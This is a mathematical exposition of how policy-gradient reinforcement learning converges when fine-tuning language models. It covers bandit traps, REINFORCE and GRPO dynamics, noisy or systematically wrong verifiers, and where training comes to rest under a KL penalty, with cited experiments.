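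A run can sometimes escape a saddle point even though the noise vanishes there. In the two-weight example, where $z=\theta_1\theta_2$, the origin is a saddle point. Every sampled update is a multiple of $(\theta_2,\theta_1)$, so both the mean field and the noise are zero at the origin, and neither theorem applies. But each step multiplies the sum $u=\theta_1+\theta_2$ by $1+\eta_n g_n$, where $g_n$ is the sampled update of the logit. Near the origin, $g_n$ averages about $0.08$. With step sizes like $1/n$, the average part of $\log |u|$ therefore grows without bound while the accumulated noise stays finite. So unless $u$ starts at zero, it can't shrink to zero, and the run ends on the curve of good policies.

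### At a corner the noise disappears

A corner is a policy that always gives the same answer. A softmax policy can only approach a corner, as its logits go to infinity. On the two-answer prompt, the sampled REINFORCE update has variance $p(1-p)^3$ without a baseline and $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2$ with the mean reward as baseline. Both variances go to zero at $p=0$ and at $p=1$, because a policy that almost always gives one answer almost always makes the same tiny update.

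Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, call such a point a noiseless trap and study an old learning rule that has one. Let $X$ be the probability of choosing the better of two options. The better option succeeds with probability $p_A$ and the worse one with $p_B$. $X$ rises by $\gamma(1-X)$ when the better option is chosen and succeeds, falls by $\gamma X$ when the worse one is chosen and succeeds, and otherwise stays the same. The mean field is $(p_A-p_B)X(1-X)$, so every ODE solution that starts strictly between 0 and 1 converges to $X=1$.

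The noisy rule can still converge to 0. When $X$ is small, most changes multiply it by $1-\gamma$, and occasionally a success of the better option raises it by almost $\gamma$. The average change is upward only because of these rare jumps. If none comes for a while, $X$ gets so small that one may never come. For a constant step, Lamberton and colleagues show that this happens with probability at least $(1-X_0)^{1/(p_B\gamma)}$, where $X_0$ is the starting value. For $X_0=0.1$, $p_B=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.1$, this bound is about 27%. If $\gamma$ is 0.01 instead, it is about two in a million.

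Step sizes that meet the usual conditions, such as $n^{-0.6}$, can still lead to the worse option. For steps $\gamma_n = (C/(n+C))^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha \le 1$, the rule is safe from every starting point only if $\alpha=1$ and $C\le 1/p_B$. Safe schedules can converge very slowly. According to *How fast is the bandit?*, a 2005 follow-up, increasing $C$ speeds up convergence, up to the point where failure becomes possible. At $C=1$, $p_A=0.6$ and $p_B=0.5$, the error shrinks like $n^{-0.1}$, so reducing it tenfold takes ten billion times as many updates.

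### Exact gradients reach the best answer

REINFORCE with a softmax policy behaves better. Suppose one prompt has $K$ possible answers, each with its own logit and a fixed reward $r(a)$ between 0 and 1. This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines. The exact gradient of the expected reward $\bar r$ with respect to the logit of answer $a$ is

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial\theta(a)} = \pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a)-\bar r\bigr).$$

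*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that small steps along this gradient lead to the best answer $a^*$ from any finite starting point. The first part of the proof is an inequality, which holds when the best answer is unique:

$$\|\nabla \bar r\| \ge \pi(a^*)\,\bigl(r(a^*)-\bar r\bigr).$$

So if the gradient is small, either the policy is nearly optimal or the best answer is rare. The second part shows that the best answer's probability never falls below some positive number $c$ during the run. With a step size of $2/5$, the gap $r(a^*)-\bar r$ is then at most $5/(c^2t)$ after $t$ updates. The gap also can't shrink faster than $1/t$, because it is eventually at least $\Delta^2/(6t)$, where $\Delta$ is the best answer's lead over the second best.

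The constant $c$ can make a large difference. In one example without noise, three answers have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves toward the second-best answer and takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

### When sampling locks in a worse answer

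The factor $\pi(a)$ in the gradient slows learning about rare answers. The natural policy gradient removes this factor by measuring step size as the change in the policy's probabilities rather than in its parameters. Each logit then rises by $\eta\,r(a)$, and with exact rewards the gap to the best answer shrinks exponentially.

In practice the rewards of unsampled answers are unknown, so the sampled version raises only the logit of the sampled answer, by $\eta\,r(a)/\pi(a)$, which is correct on average. But Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, prove that with positive rewards this method has a positive probability of converging to any of the answers, including the worst. Each time a bad answer is sampled, the update makes that answer more likely to be sampled again.

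Suppose two answers earn 1 and 0.5, the policy starts at even odds, and $\eta=1$. If the first sample is the worse answer, its probability rises to 0.73, then to 0.84 after a second such sample and 0.91 after a third. Multiplying the probabilities along this sequence gives about a 24% chance that the policy never samples the better answer, even though the reward is correct and the average update direction is exact.

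To compare methods, Mei and colleagues define the committal rate. Imagine that the policy samples answer $a$ at every update, forever. The committal rate measures how fast the method then rules out everything else:

$$\kappa(a) = \sup\Bigl\{\alpha\ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\, t^{\alpha}\,[\,1-\pi_t(a)\,]<\infty\Bigr\}.$$

The rate is 2 if the other answers' total probability falls like $1/t^2$, and infinite if it falls exponentially, as with the sampled natural gradient. Their theorem states that a method can converge to the best answer with probability one only if $\kappa(a)\le 1$ for every worse answer $a$ with positive initial probability.

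The threshold of 1 comes from multiplying the probabilities of sampling $a$ at each update, which gives the chance of sampling $a$ forever. Starting at $t=2$, if those probabilities are $1-1/t$, the product up to update $T$ is $1/T$, which goes to zero. If they are $1-1/t^2$, the infinite product is $1/2$. The safe range $C\le 1/p_B$ in the older bandit rule comes from the same calculation, since a long run of successes for the worse option makes $X$ fall roughly like $n^{-Cp_B}$.

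A low committal rate doesn't guarantee that a method reaches the best answer, since a method that never updates has a rate of zero. But the theorem implies a trade-off. Suppose a method commits to the best answer and to some worse answer at the same rate, and no sequence of samples raises the best answer's probability faster than sampling that answer every time. Such a method can't both reach the best answer with probability one and have any chance of converging faster than $1/t$. Mei and colleagues use this to explain why practitioners often need several random seeds for algorithms such as PPO, which they treat as relatives of the natural gradient. They also prove that picking the best of enough independent runs makes the chance of failure as small as one likes.

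The explanation probably fits language-model training less well, because most methods subtract a baseline. If the baseline is the policy's mean reward, an answer that already has nearly all the probability receives a reward almost equal to the baseline, so sampling it again hardly changes its logit. With GRPO, a group that consists only of this answer doesn't change its logit at all. With a right-or-wrong checker, a wrong answer receives zero reward, so sampling it can't raise its own logit even without a baseline. Mei and colleagues give an example in which a well-chosen baseline restores convergence even though the variance of the updates still grows without bound.

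### Why REINFORCE doesn't need shrinking steps

REINFORCE has a committal rate of exactly 1. When it samples answer $a$, it raises that answer's logit by $\eta\,(1-\pi(a))\,r(a)$, and the factor $1-\pi(a)$ shrinks as $\pi(a)$ approaches 1. If the two-answer policy keeps sampling a wrong answer with reward $r$, the other answer's probability falls roughly like $1/(\eta r t)$. A larger step size changes the constant but not the $1/t$ rate, so these probabilities still sum to infinity and the policy eventually samples the other answer.

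*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that REINFORCE converges to the best answer with probability one for any constant step size. The result assumes that each answer has its own logit, rewards are bounded but may be noisy, and no two answers have the same average reward. The proof tracks how often the policy samples each answer.

The argument starts from the standard lemma that, with probability one, the policy samples an answer infinitely often if and only if that answer's probabilities over the run sum to infinity. So if the policy samples an answer only finitely often, that answer's probabilities have a finite sum. Its logit then stays bounded, because each update that samples a different answer moves the logit by at most a constant multiple of the first answer's probability.

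Suppose the policy samples only one answer, $a$, infinitely often. The logits of all the other answers then stay bounded. The total movement of $a$'s logit is also finite, because each update to it contains the factor $1-\pi(a)$, the sum of the other answers' probabilities. But if all logits are bounded, every answer's probability stays above some positive number, and the policy samples all of them infinitely often. This contradicts the assumption, so the policy must sample at least two answers infinitely often.

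The best answer must recur, meaning that the policy samples it infinitely often. If it didn't, the worst recurring answer would earn less than the policy's average, so its logit would drift down and stay bounded above. The best answer's logit would stay bounded below, because the policy would sample it only finitely often. The ratio of the worst recurring answer's probability to the best answer's would then be bounded, but that ratio must grow without limit if only the first of them recurs. Once the best answer recurs, the same kind of drift removes the worst recurring answer, then the next worst, until only the best has any probability left.

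The noise doesn't overturn this drift, because both become small near a corner. On the two-answer prompt, the average update near $p=1$ is about $1-p$, and its variance is at most about $1-p$. If $S$ is the sum of $1-p$ over many updates, the total drift grows like $S$, while the total noise grows only like $\sqrt S$, up to logarithmic factors. In classical theory, the steps shrink to control noise that stays the same size at the endpoint. Here the updates shrink near the corner without smaller steps, because the policy is a softmax. With a KL penalty, noise persists at the rest point, so the steps must still shrink for the run to settle.

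The paper also reports simulations with four answers whose average rewards were 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. An earlier theorem would have required a step size below about 0.00007. With step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs at each setting approached the best answer quickly. After a million updates, one run in ten was still far from the best answer with a step size of 100, as were three in ten with a step size of 1,000. The paper's theorem covers those runs too, but it doesn't establish how long they will take.

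### When answers share parameters

All of a language model's answers depend on the same parameters, rather than each having a separate logit, so raising one answer's probability also changes the others'. Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025) study the simplest case in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*. Each answer has a fixed list of numbers $\phi_a$, called its features, and its logit is the inner product $\langle\phi_a,\theta\rangle$ of those features with the shared parameters $\theta$.

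Sharing can turn an unstable corner into an attractor. In two of their examples, four answers earn 9, 8, 7 and 6, and each has two features:

| Reward | Features, first example | Features, second example |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |
| 8 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 7 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 6 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

In the first example, following the exact gradient with a suitable step size leads to the best answer from every starting point. In the second, it never reaches the best answer from some starting points. When $\theta=(0,L)$ with $L$ large, the logits, from highest reward to lowest, are $-2L$, $L$, $0$ and $0$, so almost all the probability is on the answer that earns 8. Relative to that answer, the two worse answers have odds of $e^{-L}$ each, while the best answer has odds of only $e^{-3L}$. The expected reward is therefore about $8-3e^{-L}+e^{-3L}$, which rises with $L$.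 Gradient updates increase $L$ further, which lowers the odds of the worse answers but lowers those of the best answer even faster.

Most earlier theory judged features by how closely a linear function of them could match the rewards. That error is 14.2 in the first example and 14.3 in the second, so it doesn't explain the difference. In another pair of examples, the error is zero in both, yet one always converges and the other can fail.

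Their own conditions concern order and direction. The first is that some linear function of the features ranks the answers in the same order as their rewards do. The second applies to any answers $i$, $j$ and $k$ for which $i$ earns more than both $j$ and $k$:

$$\langle \phi_i-\phi_j,\ \phi_{a^*}-\phi_k\rangle \ge 0,$$

with strict inequality if $i$ is the best answer or $j=k$. When $j=k$, this means that moving the parameters so as to favour $i$ over a worse answer $k$ also favours the best answer over $k$. For the answers that earn 8 and 7, the inner product is 3 in the first example and −1 in the second.

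If the average rewards are all different and both conditions hold, sampled REINFORCE with a small enough constant step converges to the best answer with probability one. For an arbitrary constant step, the second condition is enough. Separate logits satisfy both conditions automatically. It is much less clear that a language model does, because its features change during training and Lin and colleagues leave nonlinear models to future work. So even with a correct reward and exact gradients, these results don't guarantee that a network will move away from a worse answer. Large steps with shared parameters can also make training collapse.

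### Plateaus from rare correct answers

Even when convergence is certain, it can take too long to matter. On the two-answer prompt the logit follows $\dot z=p(1-p)$, so the probability of the right answer follows

$$\dot p = p^2(1-p)^2.$$

When $p$ is small, this is nearly $\dot p=p^2$, and going from a small probability $s$ to a much larger one takes about $1/s$ units of ODE time. Going from $s=0.0001$ to a probability of 0.5 takes 10,017 units by the exact calculation, or about 100,000 updates at a step size of 0.1. About half of that time is spent on the first doubling, from 0.01% to 0.02%. Someone watching the reward curve would see a flat line and might reasonably conclude that training had converged.

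Counting samples gives the same number. With no baseline and one answer per update, only a right answer moves the logit, and while right answers are rare, each one raises it by about 0.1. Reaching even odds takes about 100 right answers, which at first come about once every 10,000 samples. A larger step would reduce the number of right answers needed, but not the wait for the first. Sampling more answers per update reduces the number of updates in that wait, but not the number of samples. GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds up the logit's average rise, but with groups of 64 only by a factor of about eight at such low success rates.

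Partial credit for the wrong answer lengthens the plateau. If the right answer earns $\Delta$ more reward than the wrong one, the plateau lasts about $1/(\Delta s)$, so a wrong answer that earns 0.9 instead of 0 makes it ten times as long. But a real model trains on many prompts at once, and progress on easier ones can raise $s$ on a hard one. The one-prompt estimate is therefore most relevant to problems that share little with those the model can already solve.

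Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes when the standard deviation of its reward under the policy is small, even if the expected reward is far from its maximum. A short calculation shows why. The gradient is the average of $(r-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

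$$\|\nabla\bar r\| \le \text{std}(r)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\|^2}.$$

On the two-answer prompt, both factors equal $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and the bound is exact. Unlike the bandit theorems, it doesn't require separate logits, so it also applies to neural networks.

This also applies to learned reward models. A reward model that gives 1 to the right answer and 0.99 to the wrong one ranks them correctly, but the policy takes a hundred times as long to learn the right answer as it would with scores of 1 and 0. AdamW's rescaling can undo this if the gap shrinks by the same factor on every prompt, but not if the scores are well spread on some prompts and bunched together on others.

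In experiments on a fine-tuning benchmark and in controlled settings, Razin and colleagues found that such vanishing gradients were common and made reward maximisation extremely slow. The most promising remedy they explored was the usual practice of supervised fine-tuning on example answers before reward-based training. The two-answer prompt gives a rough idea of how large the benefit can be. Supervised training on the right answer moves the logit at speed $1-p$, which is close to its maximum when the answer is rare, so raising the probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 takes fewer than 5 units of ODE time. Reward-based training then needs about 108 units to reach even odds, compared with 10,017 if it starts from 0.0001.

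## Do random errors in the reward change where training ends, or only how fast it gets there?

Real checkers reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones. Suppose these errors are random, meaning that each verdict is independent and its odds depend only on whether the answer is right. *Rate or Fate?* concludes that such errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, as long as the checker does better than chance. This holds for a single prompt without a KL penalty, although the slowdown can be much larger than the paper's rule of thumb predicts. The conclusion fails when the checker repeats the same mistake.

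### The average update with an unreliable checker

Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the probability that the checker accepts a right answer, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Their difference,

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR},$$

is Youden's index, which comes from the evaluation of medical tests. A perfect checker has $J=1$, and one that ignores the answer has $J=0$. A checker that rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones has $J=0.7$.

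*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average observed reward is FPR plus $J$ times the true reward. In REINFORCE, the constant FPR acts like a baseline and drops out, so the average update is $J$ times the error-free one. This is true for any network, and for many prompts at once if they share the same error rates. With $J=0.7$, the ODE follows the same path as with a perfect checker but takes 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as long.

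This equivalence doesn't hold with a KL penalty, because the errors shrink the reward term but not the penalty. On the earlier two-answer prompt with $\beta=0.5$, a checker with $J=0.7$ lowers the resting policy's share of right answers from 65% to about 50%.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change too. Take one prompt without a penalty. From here on, let $p$ be the share of wrong answers and $s=1-p$ the share of right ones. The checker accepts an average answer with probability

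$$q = (1-p)\,\text{TPR} + p\,\text{FPR} = \text{TPR} - Jp,$$

and the standard deviation of the reward is $\sigma(p)=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. In a large group, a right answer therefore has an average advantage of $(\text{TPR}-q)/\sigma = Jp/\sigma$, and a wrong one has $(\text{FPR}-q)/\sigma = -J(1-p)/\sigma$.

Let $z$ be the log-odds of a wrong answer. With the same gradients as on the earlier two-answer prompt, now $1-p$ for a wrong answer and $-p$ for a right one, the average change in $z$ per update is

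$$\eta\left[p(1-p)\cdot\frac{-J(1-p)}{\sigma} + (1-p)(-p)\cdot\frac{Jp}{\sigma}\right] = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p(1-p).$$

A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Here $t$ counts updates, and $\eta t$ is the ODE time of the earlier sections. With several right and wrong answers, each with its own logit, the right-hand side is multiplied by a positive factor of at most 2, so its sign doesn't change. The factor depends on how evenly the policy spreads its probability among the right answers and among the wrong ones.

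### A threshold at zero

Everything on the right-hand side except $J$ is positive while $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The sign of $J$ alone therefore decides the direction:

- If $J>0$, the share of wrong answers falls toward 0. The rest point $p=0$ attracts every solution that starts between the two corners, and $p=1$ repels them.
- If $J=0$, every value of $p$ is a rest point. Single updates still move the policy, but in no preferred direction.
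- If $J<0$, the two corners swap roles and the policy unlearns whatever it could do.

With errors of both kinds, the squared terms make the slope of the mean field zero at both corners. The usual stability test, which relies on the slope at a rest point, is therefore inconclusive, and the policy approaches its corner at a polynomial rate rather than an exponential one.

For a perfect checker, $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and the equation becomes $dp/dt = -\eta\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$. This is the earlier GRPO equation for the two-answer prompt, rewritten for the share of wrong answers. Its exact solution is easiest to use through the quantity

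$$\varphi(p) = \frac{2p-1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

which falls at the constant speed $\eta/2$. Going from $p_0$ to $p_1$ therefore takes $\eta t = 2[\varphi(p_0)-\varphi(p_1)]$. At 80% wrong answers $\varphi=1.5$, and at 20% it is $-1.5$, so the trip takes $\eta t = 6$, or 60 updates at a step size of 0.1. At 1% wrong answers $\varphi\approx-9.85$, and getting there from 80% takes about 22.7. Progress is fastest at even odds.

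### How large is the slowdown?

*Rate or Fate?* offers a rule of thumb that training takes $1/J$ times as long, so that $J=0.5$ doubles the number of steps. That is exact for REINFORCE. For GRPO, dividing the error-free speed by the speed with errors gives a different factor,

$$\frac{\sigma(p)}{J\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

which depends on how far training has got. It equals $1/J$ at even odds if the checker makes both kinds of error equally often. Elsewhere it can be much larger. The next table gives the ODE time needed to get from 80% wrong answers to a lower share, for two checkers that both have $J=0.7$:

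| Share of wrong answers | Perfect checker | Accepts 30% of wrong answers | Rejects 30% of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 1% | 22.7 | 28.6 | 76 |
| 0.1% | 66 | 81 | 670 |

False negatives, which are right answers that the checker rejects, slow training mainly near the end. With a perfect checker, dividing by a small standard deviation gives each of the last few mistakes a large negative advantage, and the share of wrong answers falls like $4/(\eta t)^2$. If the checker also rejects some right answers, the standard deviation levels off at $\sigma_0=\sqrt{\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR})}$, where FNR $=1-$ TPR is the false-negative rate, and the share of wrong answers falls only like $\sigma_0/(J\eta t)$. The slowdown grows as errors become rarer, so reaching 1% wrong answers takes 3.4 times as long and reaching 0.1% takes 10 times as long. The endpoint is still the same,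 but a run with a fixed budget could easily stop well short of it.

False positives slow training at the start, when right answers are rare and wrongly accepted ones outnumber them. Raising the share of right answers from 1% to 20% takes an ODE time of 17 with a perfect checker, 20 with one that rejects 30% of right answers, and 68 with one that accepts 30% of wrong answers.

### Groups without a single success

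These times assume that the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to the true values. Real groups often have only 8 or 16 answers, and if the success probability $s$ is far below 1 divided by the group size, most groups contain no right answer. With $s=0.0001$ and 16 samples, 99.84% of groups contain no right answer and so provide no learning signal.

Suppose the checker is perfect and a group of $G$ answers contains $k$ right ones. Each right answer then has the advantage $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, and each wrong one has $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. Multiplying by the gradients $1-s$ and $-s$ and averaging over the group gives the log-odds of a right answer a push of

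$$\frac{1}{G}\sqrt{k(G-k)}\,\bigl[(1-s)+s\bigr] = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

In a very large group $k/G$ is close to $s$, and the push is the mean-field value $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, or about $\sqrt s$ when $s$ is small. In a small group with rare successes, only the case $k=1$ matters. It has probability of about $Gs$ and gives a push of $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the average is $s\sqrt{G-1}$. The mean-field equation therefore overstates the push by a factor of

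$$\frac{\sqrt s}{s\sqrt{G-1}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{s(G-1)}},$$

which is about 26 for $s=0.0001$ and $G=16$. From that starting point, reaching even odds takes an ODE time of about 2,600 rather than the 200 that the large-group equation gives.

*Rate or Fate?* treats finite groups as a source of extra noise around the mean field. They also change the mean field itself. The threshold survives, however. With an unreliable checker, let $k$ count accepted answers instead of right ones. The average push is then

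$$\frac{J\,s(1-s)}{q(1-q)}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\right],$$

where the fraction in front is the difference between the chance that an accepted answer is right and the chance that a rejected one is. Its sign is the sign of $J$ for every group size.

The correction also changes the end of training. Once wrong answers are much rarer than one per group, the perfect checker's $1/t^2$ tail becomes a $1/t$ tail too. With groups of 16, going from 1% wrong answers to 0.1% takes an ODE time of about 240 with a perfect checker and about 620 with one that rejects 30% of right answers. The ratio is 2.6, compared with almost 14 in the large-group equation. In real groups, false negatives therefore slow late training only by a constant factor, mainly because the perfect checker's tail is slower than in the large-group equation.

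### Training runs with random errors

*Rate or Fate?* tests the threshold by training the 3-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems. Unit tests check each program, and their verdicts are then flipped at random at chosen rates. Each setting had five runs with different random seeds. Each run lasted 1,410 steps and used GRPO with groups of 8 and no KL penalty. Accuracy on 594 held-out problems started at about 12.8%.

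The last two columns of the table below show the starting speed relative to training with a perfect checker, calculated from the formulas above on the crude assumption that the model solves every problem 13% of the time.

| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy | Change relative to the error-free gain | Calculated speed, large groups | Calculated speed, groups of 8 |
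|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −1.58 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

As the theory predicts, accuracy rose in every setting with $J$ above zero, barely moved at zero, and collapsed in the one negative setting. For positive $J$, the predicted speeds for groups of 8 rank the settings in the observed order and are fairly close to the observed speeds. The large-group equation does not predict the gap between $J=0.7$ and the $J=0.3$ run with false negatives. Problems differ a lot in difficulty, so some of this agreement is probably luck.

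At $J=0.3$, false negatives did less harm than false positives. *Rate or Fate?* links this to the $1/t$ and $1/t^2$ tails, but those tails would make false negatives more harmful, since they lengthen the end of training. These runs stayed far from the end, at 13% to 21% accuracy, where right answers are scarce and false positives do more harm.

The collapse at $J=-0.1$ was much faster than the equation predicts. Falling from 12.8% to 0.16% should take more than a thousand times as long as rising from 12.8% to 20.8% with a perfect checker, but in the experiment both happened within 1,410 steps. One possible cause, which the paper raises, is that a deteriorating model may write longer answers. The training software gives zero reward to answers that hit the length limit, which adds false negatives and lowers $J$ further. The equation also models only one prompt, so it leaves out the damage that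 can spread from one problem to others through shared parameters.

This experiment reveals little about where training ends, because even the error-free runs stopped at 21%. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, training two models to add decimal numbers. Error-free training on this task raises accuracy from roughly 20% to 90% within 500 steps. Randomly flipping right or wrong verdicts, at rates of 20% and 50%, delayed the rise but did not significantly change the final accuracy.

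Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found something similar for Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. When they drew fresh errors for the sampled answers, the average validation reward late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the error-free result at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, though their confidence intervals allow larger losses. They also caution that clipping limits how far noise can be treated as a simple rescaling of the gradient. This is consistent with *Rate or Fate?*, which proves that clipping leaves the equation unchanged only for steps small enough that clipping hardly ever happens.

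### Errors that repeat

The derivation's result depends heavily on the assumption that all wrong answers have the same FPR. Suppose the checker accepts right answers 90% of the time and most wrong answers 10% of the time, but always accepts one particular wrong answer. If that answer makes up 1% of the wrong ones, $J$ starts at 0.79. But the always-accepted answer earns the highest average reward, so a policy that maximises reward ends up giving only that answer, and $J$ falls to −0.1 on the way. Egashira and colleagues call errors of this kind systematic, and in their experiments some systematic false positives led to a plateau or collapse that the initial error rates didn't predict.

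Wrong answer keys also produce errors that repeat. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute that this kind of training tolerates noise. Some of the evidence for tolerance came from a set of mathematics problems whose reference answers were supposedly all wrong, but they found that at least 16% of those answers were correct. They removed the correct answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the rest. Accuracy was 8% to 10% lower than with correct reference answers. When they mixed wrong references into correct data, the accuracy loss grew steadily from 1.5% with one wrong reference in ten to 9.8% when all were wrong, with no safe threshold.

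Their result mostly concerns a different kind of error from the random flips, so it contradicts those experiments less than it seems to. With a wrong reference answer, the checker always rejects the right answer and always accepts one particular wrong one. On that prompt TPR is zero and $J$ is negative, however many other prompts have correct references. The equation applies to each prompt separately, so it predicts learning on the prompts with correct references and unlearning on the rest. Averaging $J$ over the whole data set hides this. The wrong references came from the base model's own mistakes, so the model matched them easily and earned about two and a half times as much reward on them as on correct ones. Even so, the model trained only on wrong references beat the base model with one attempt per problem. The one-prompt equation can't explain that gain, which was about as large as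 the gain from rewarding only the answer's format.

Real annotation errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for translating questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 that contained mistakes. Five models trained on the original examples scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

It is less clear whether an algorithm can compensate for a checker's errors. Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces each observed reward $r$ with $(r-\text{FPR})/J$, which equals the true reward on average. The forward correction multiplies the gradient by $r-\text{TPR}$. In REINFORCE, the forward correction only subtracts a baseline, and the backward correction subtracts a baseline and rescales by $1/J$, so neither changes the average direction of the update. Cai and colleagues point out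 that standardising within the group in GRPO would cancel both corrections, so they omit that step.

One of their tests is hard to reconcile with a threshold at $J = 0$. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the answer's format. Right answers were therefore always more likely to be accepted than wrong ones, and $J$ was at least 0.35 for either format. Ordinary GRPO nevertheless lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% before training to 17.6%. With the corrections it reached 31.2% and 31.9%. The corrected runs also dropped the group standardisation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from allowing for the errors. Zhu and Kang tried the forward correction with the true noise rates on data with 50% wrong references, and found no consistent gain over ordinary GRPO.

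## Where does a KL penalty place the resting point?

On the two-answer prompt, a KL penalty gave the logit a finite rest point. When training subtracts the penalty from the expected reward, an exact formula gives the rest point for any number of answers. GRPO first divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which moves the rest point and can create several rest points. From here on, $p$ is again the probability of a right answer.

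### The reweighted reference policy

For one prompt, the penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Define a new policy by multiplying each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

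Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in $J$ cancels the reference policy and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the only maximum.

The optimum is also interior, meaning every answer with a positive reference probability keeps one, because $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is never zero. An answer with zero reference probability stays at zero, because giving it any probability would make the divergence infinite. Between any two answers, the penalised optimum shifts the log-odds by the difference in reward divided by $\beta$. On the two-answer prompt with $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$, the odds of a right answer rise from 0.25 to $0.25e \approx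 0.68$, so the policy rests at $p = 0.405$.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models usually give every token a nonzero probability, but the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. At $\beta = 0.04$, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. If all the right answers together have a reference probability of one in a trillion, the optimal policy still gives a right answer only about 7% of the time.

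### How fast does training reach it?

The objective has a single maximum over policies, but it is generally not concave in the logits, so it isn't obvious that gradient steps will find that maximum. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that they do when each answer has its own logit and the gradients are exact. The proof is for an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a uniform reference. A different reference only adds a fixed $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ to each answer's reward, so the proof also applies if every answer has a positive reference probability.

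Let $\zeta$ be the vector with entries $\beta(\theta(a)-\theta_{\text{ref}}(a)) - r(a)$, shifted so that they average zero. It is zero exactly at the optimum. For step sizes with $\eta\beta \le 1$, each update satisfies

$$\|\zeta_{t+1}\| \le \bigl(1-\eta\beta\min_a\pi_t(a)\bigr)\,\|\zeta_t\|.$$

Since $\zeta$ never grows, the differences between logits stay bounded, and no answer's probability approaches zero. The error therefore shrinks by at least a constant factor at every update. This is exponential decay, which mathematicians call a linear rate. Without the penalty, the gap to the best policy shrinks only like $1/t$.

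However, the constant factor can be very close to 1. Near the rest point of the two-answer prompt, the logit's error decays like $e^{-\beta p^*(1-p^*)t}$. With $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$, the error takes about 4 units of ODE time to fall by a factor of $e$. With $\beta = 0.1$, it takes about 55,000 units, because the weaker penalty puts the rest point close to a corner, where the gradient almost vanishes. For a language model, the smallest probability in the bound is that of some nonsensical string of tokens, which is so small that the theorem is almost no help in estimating the length of a real run.

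The same paper considers switching off the entropy bonus once the best answer has become the most likely one, so that training can continue to the unpenalised optimum. With a KL penalty toward a model that rarely gives the best answer, that answer may never become the most likely one. In the example above, the right answer is still in the minority at the penalised optimum.

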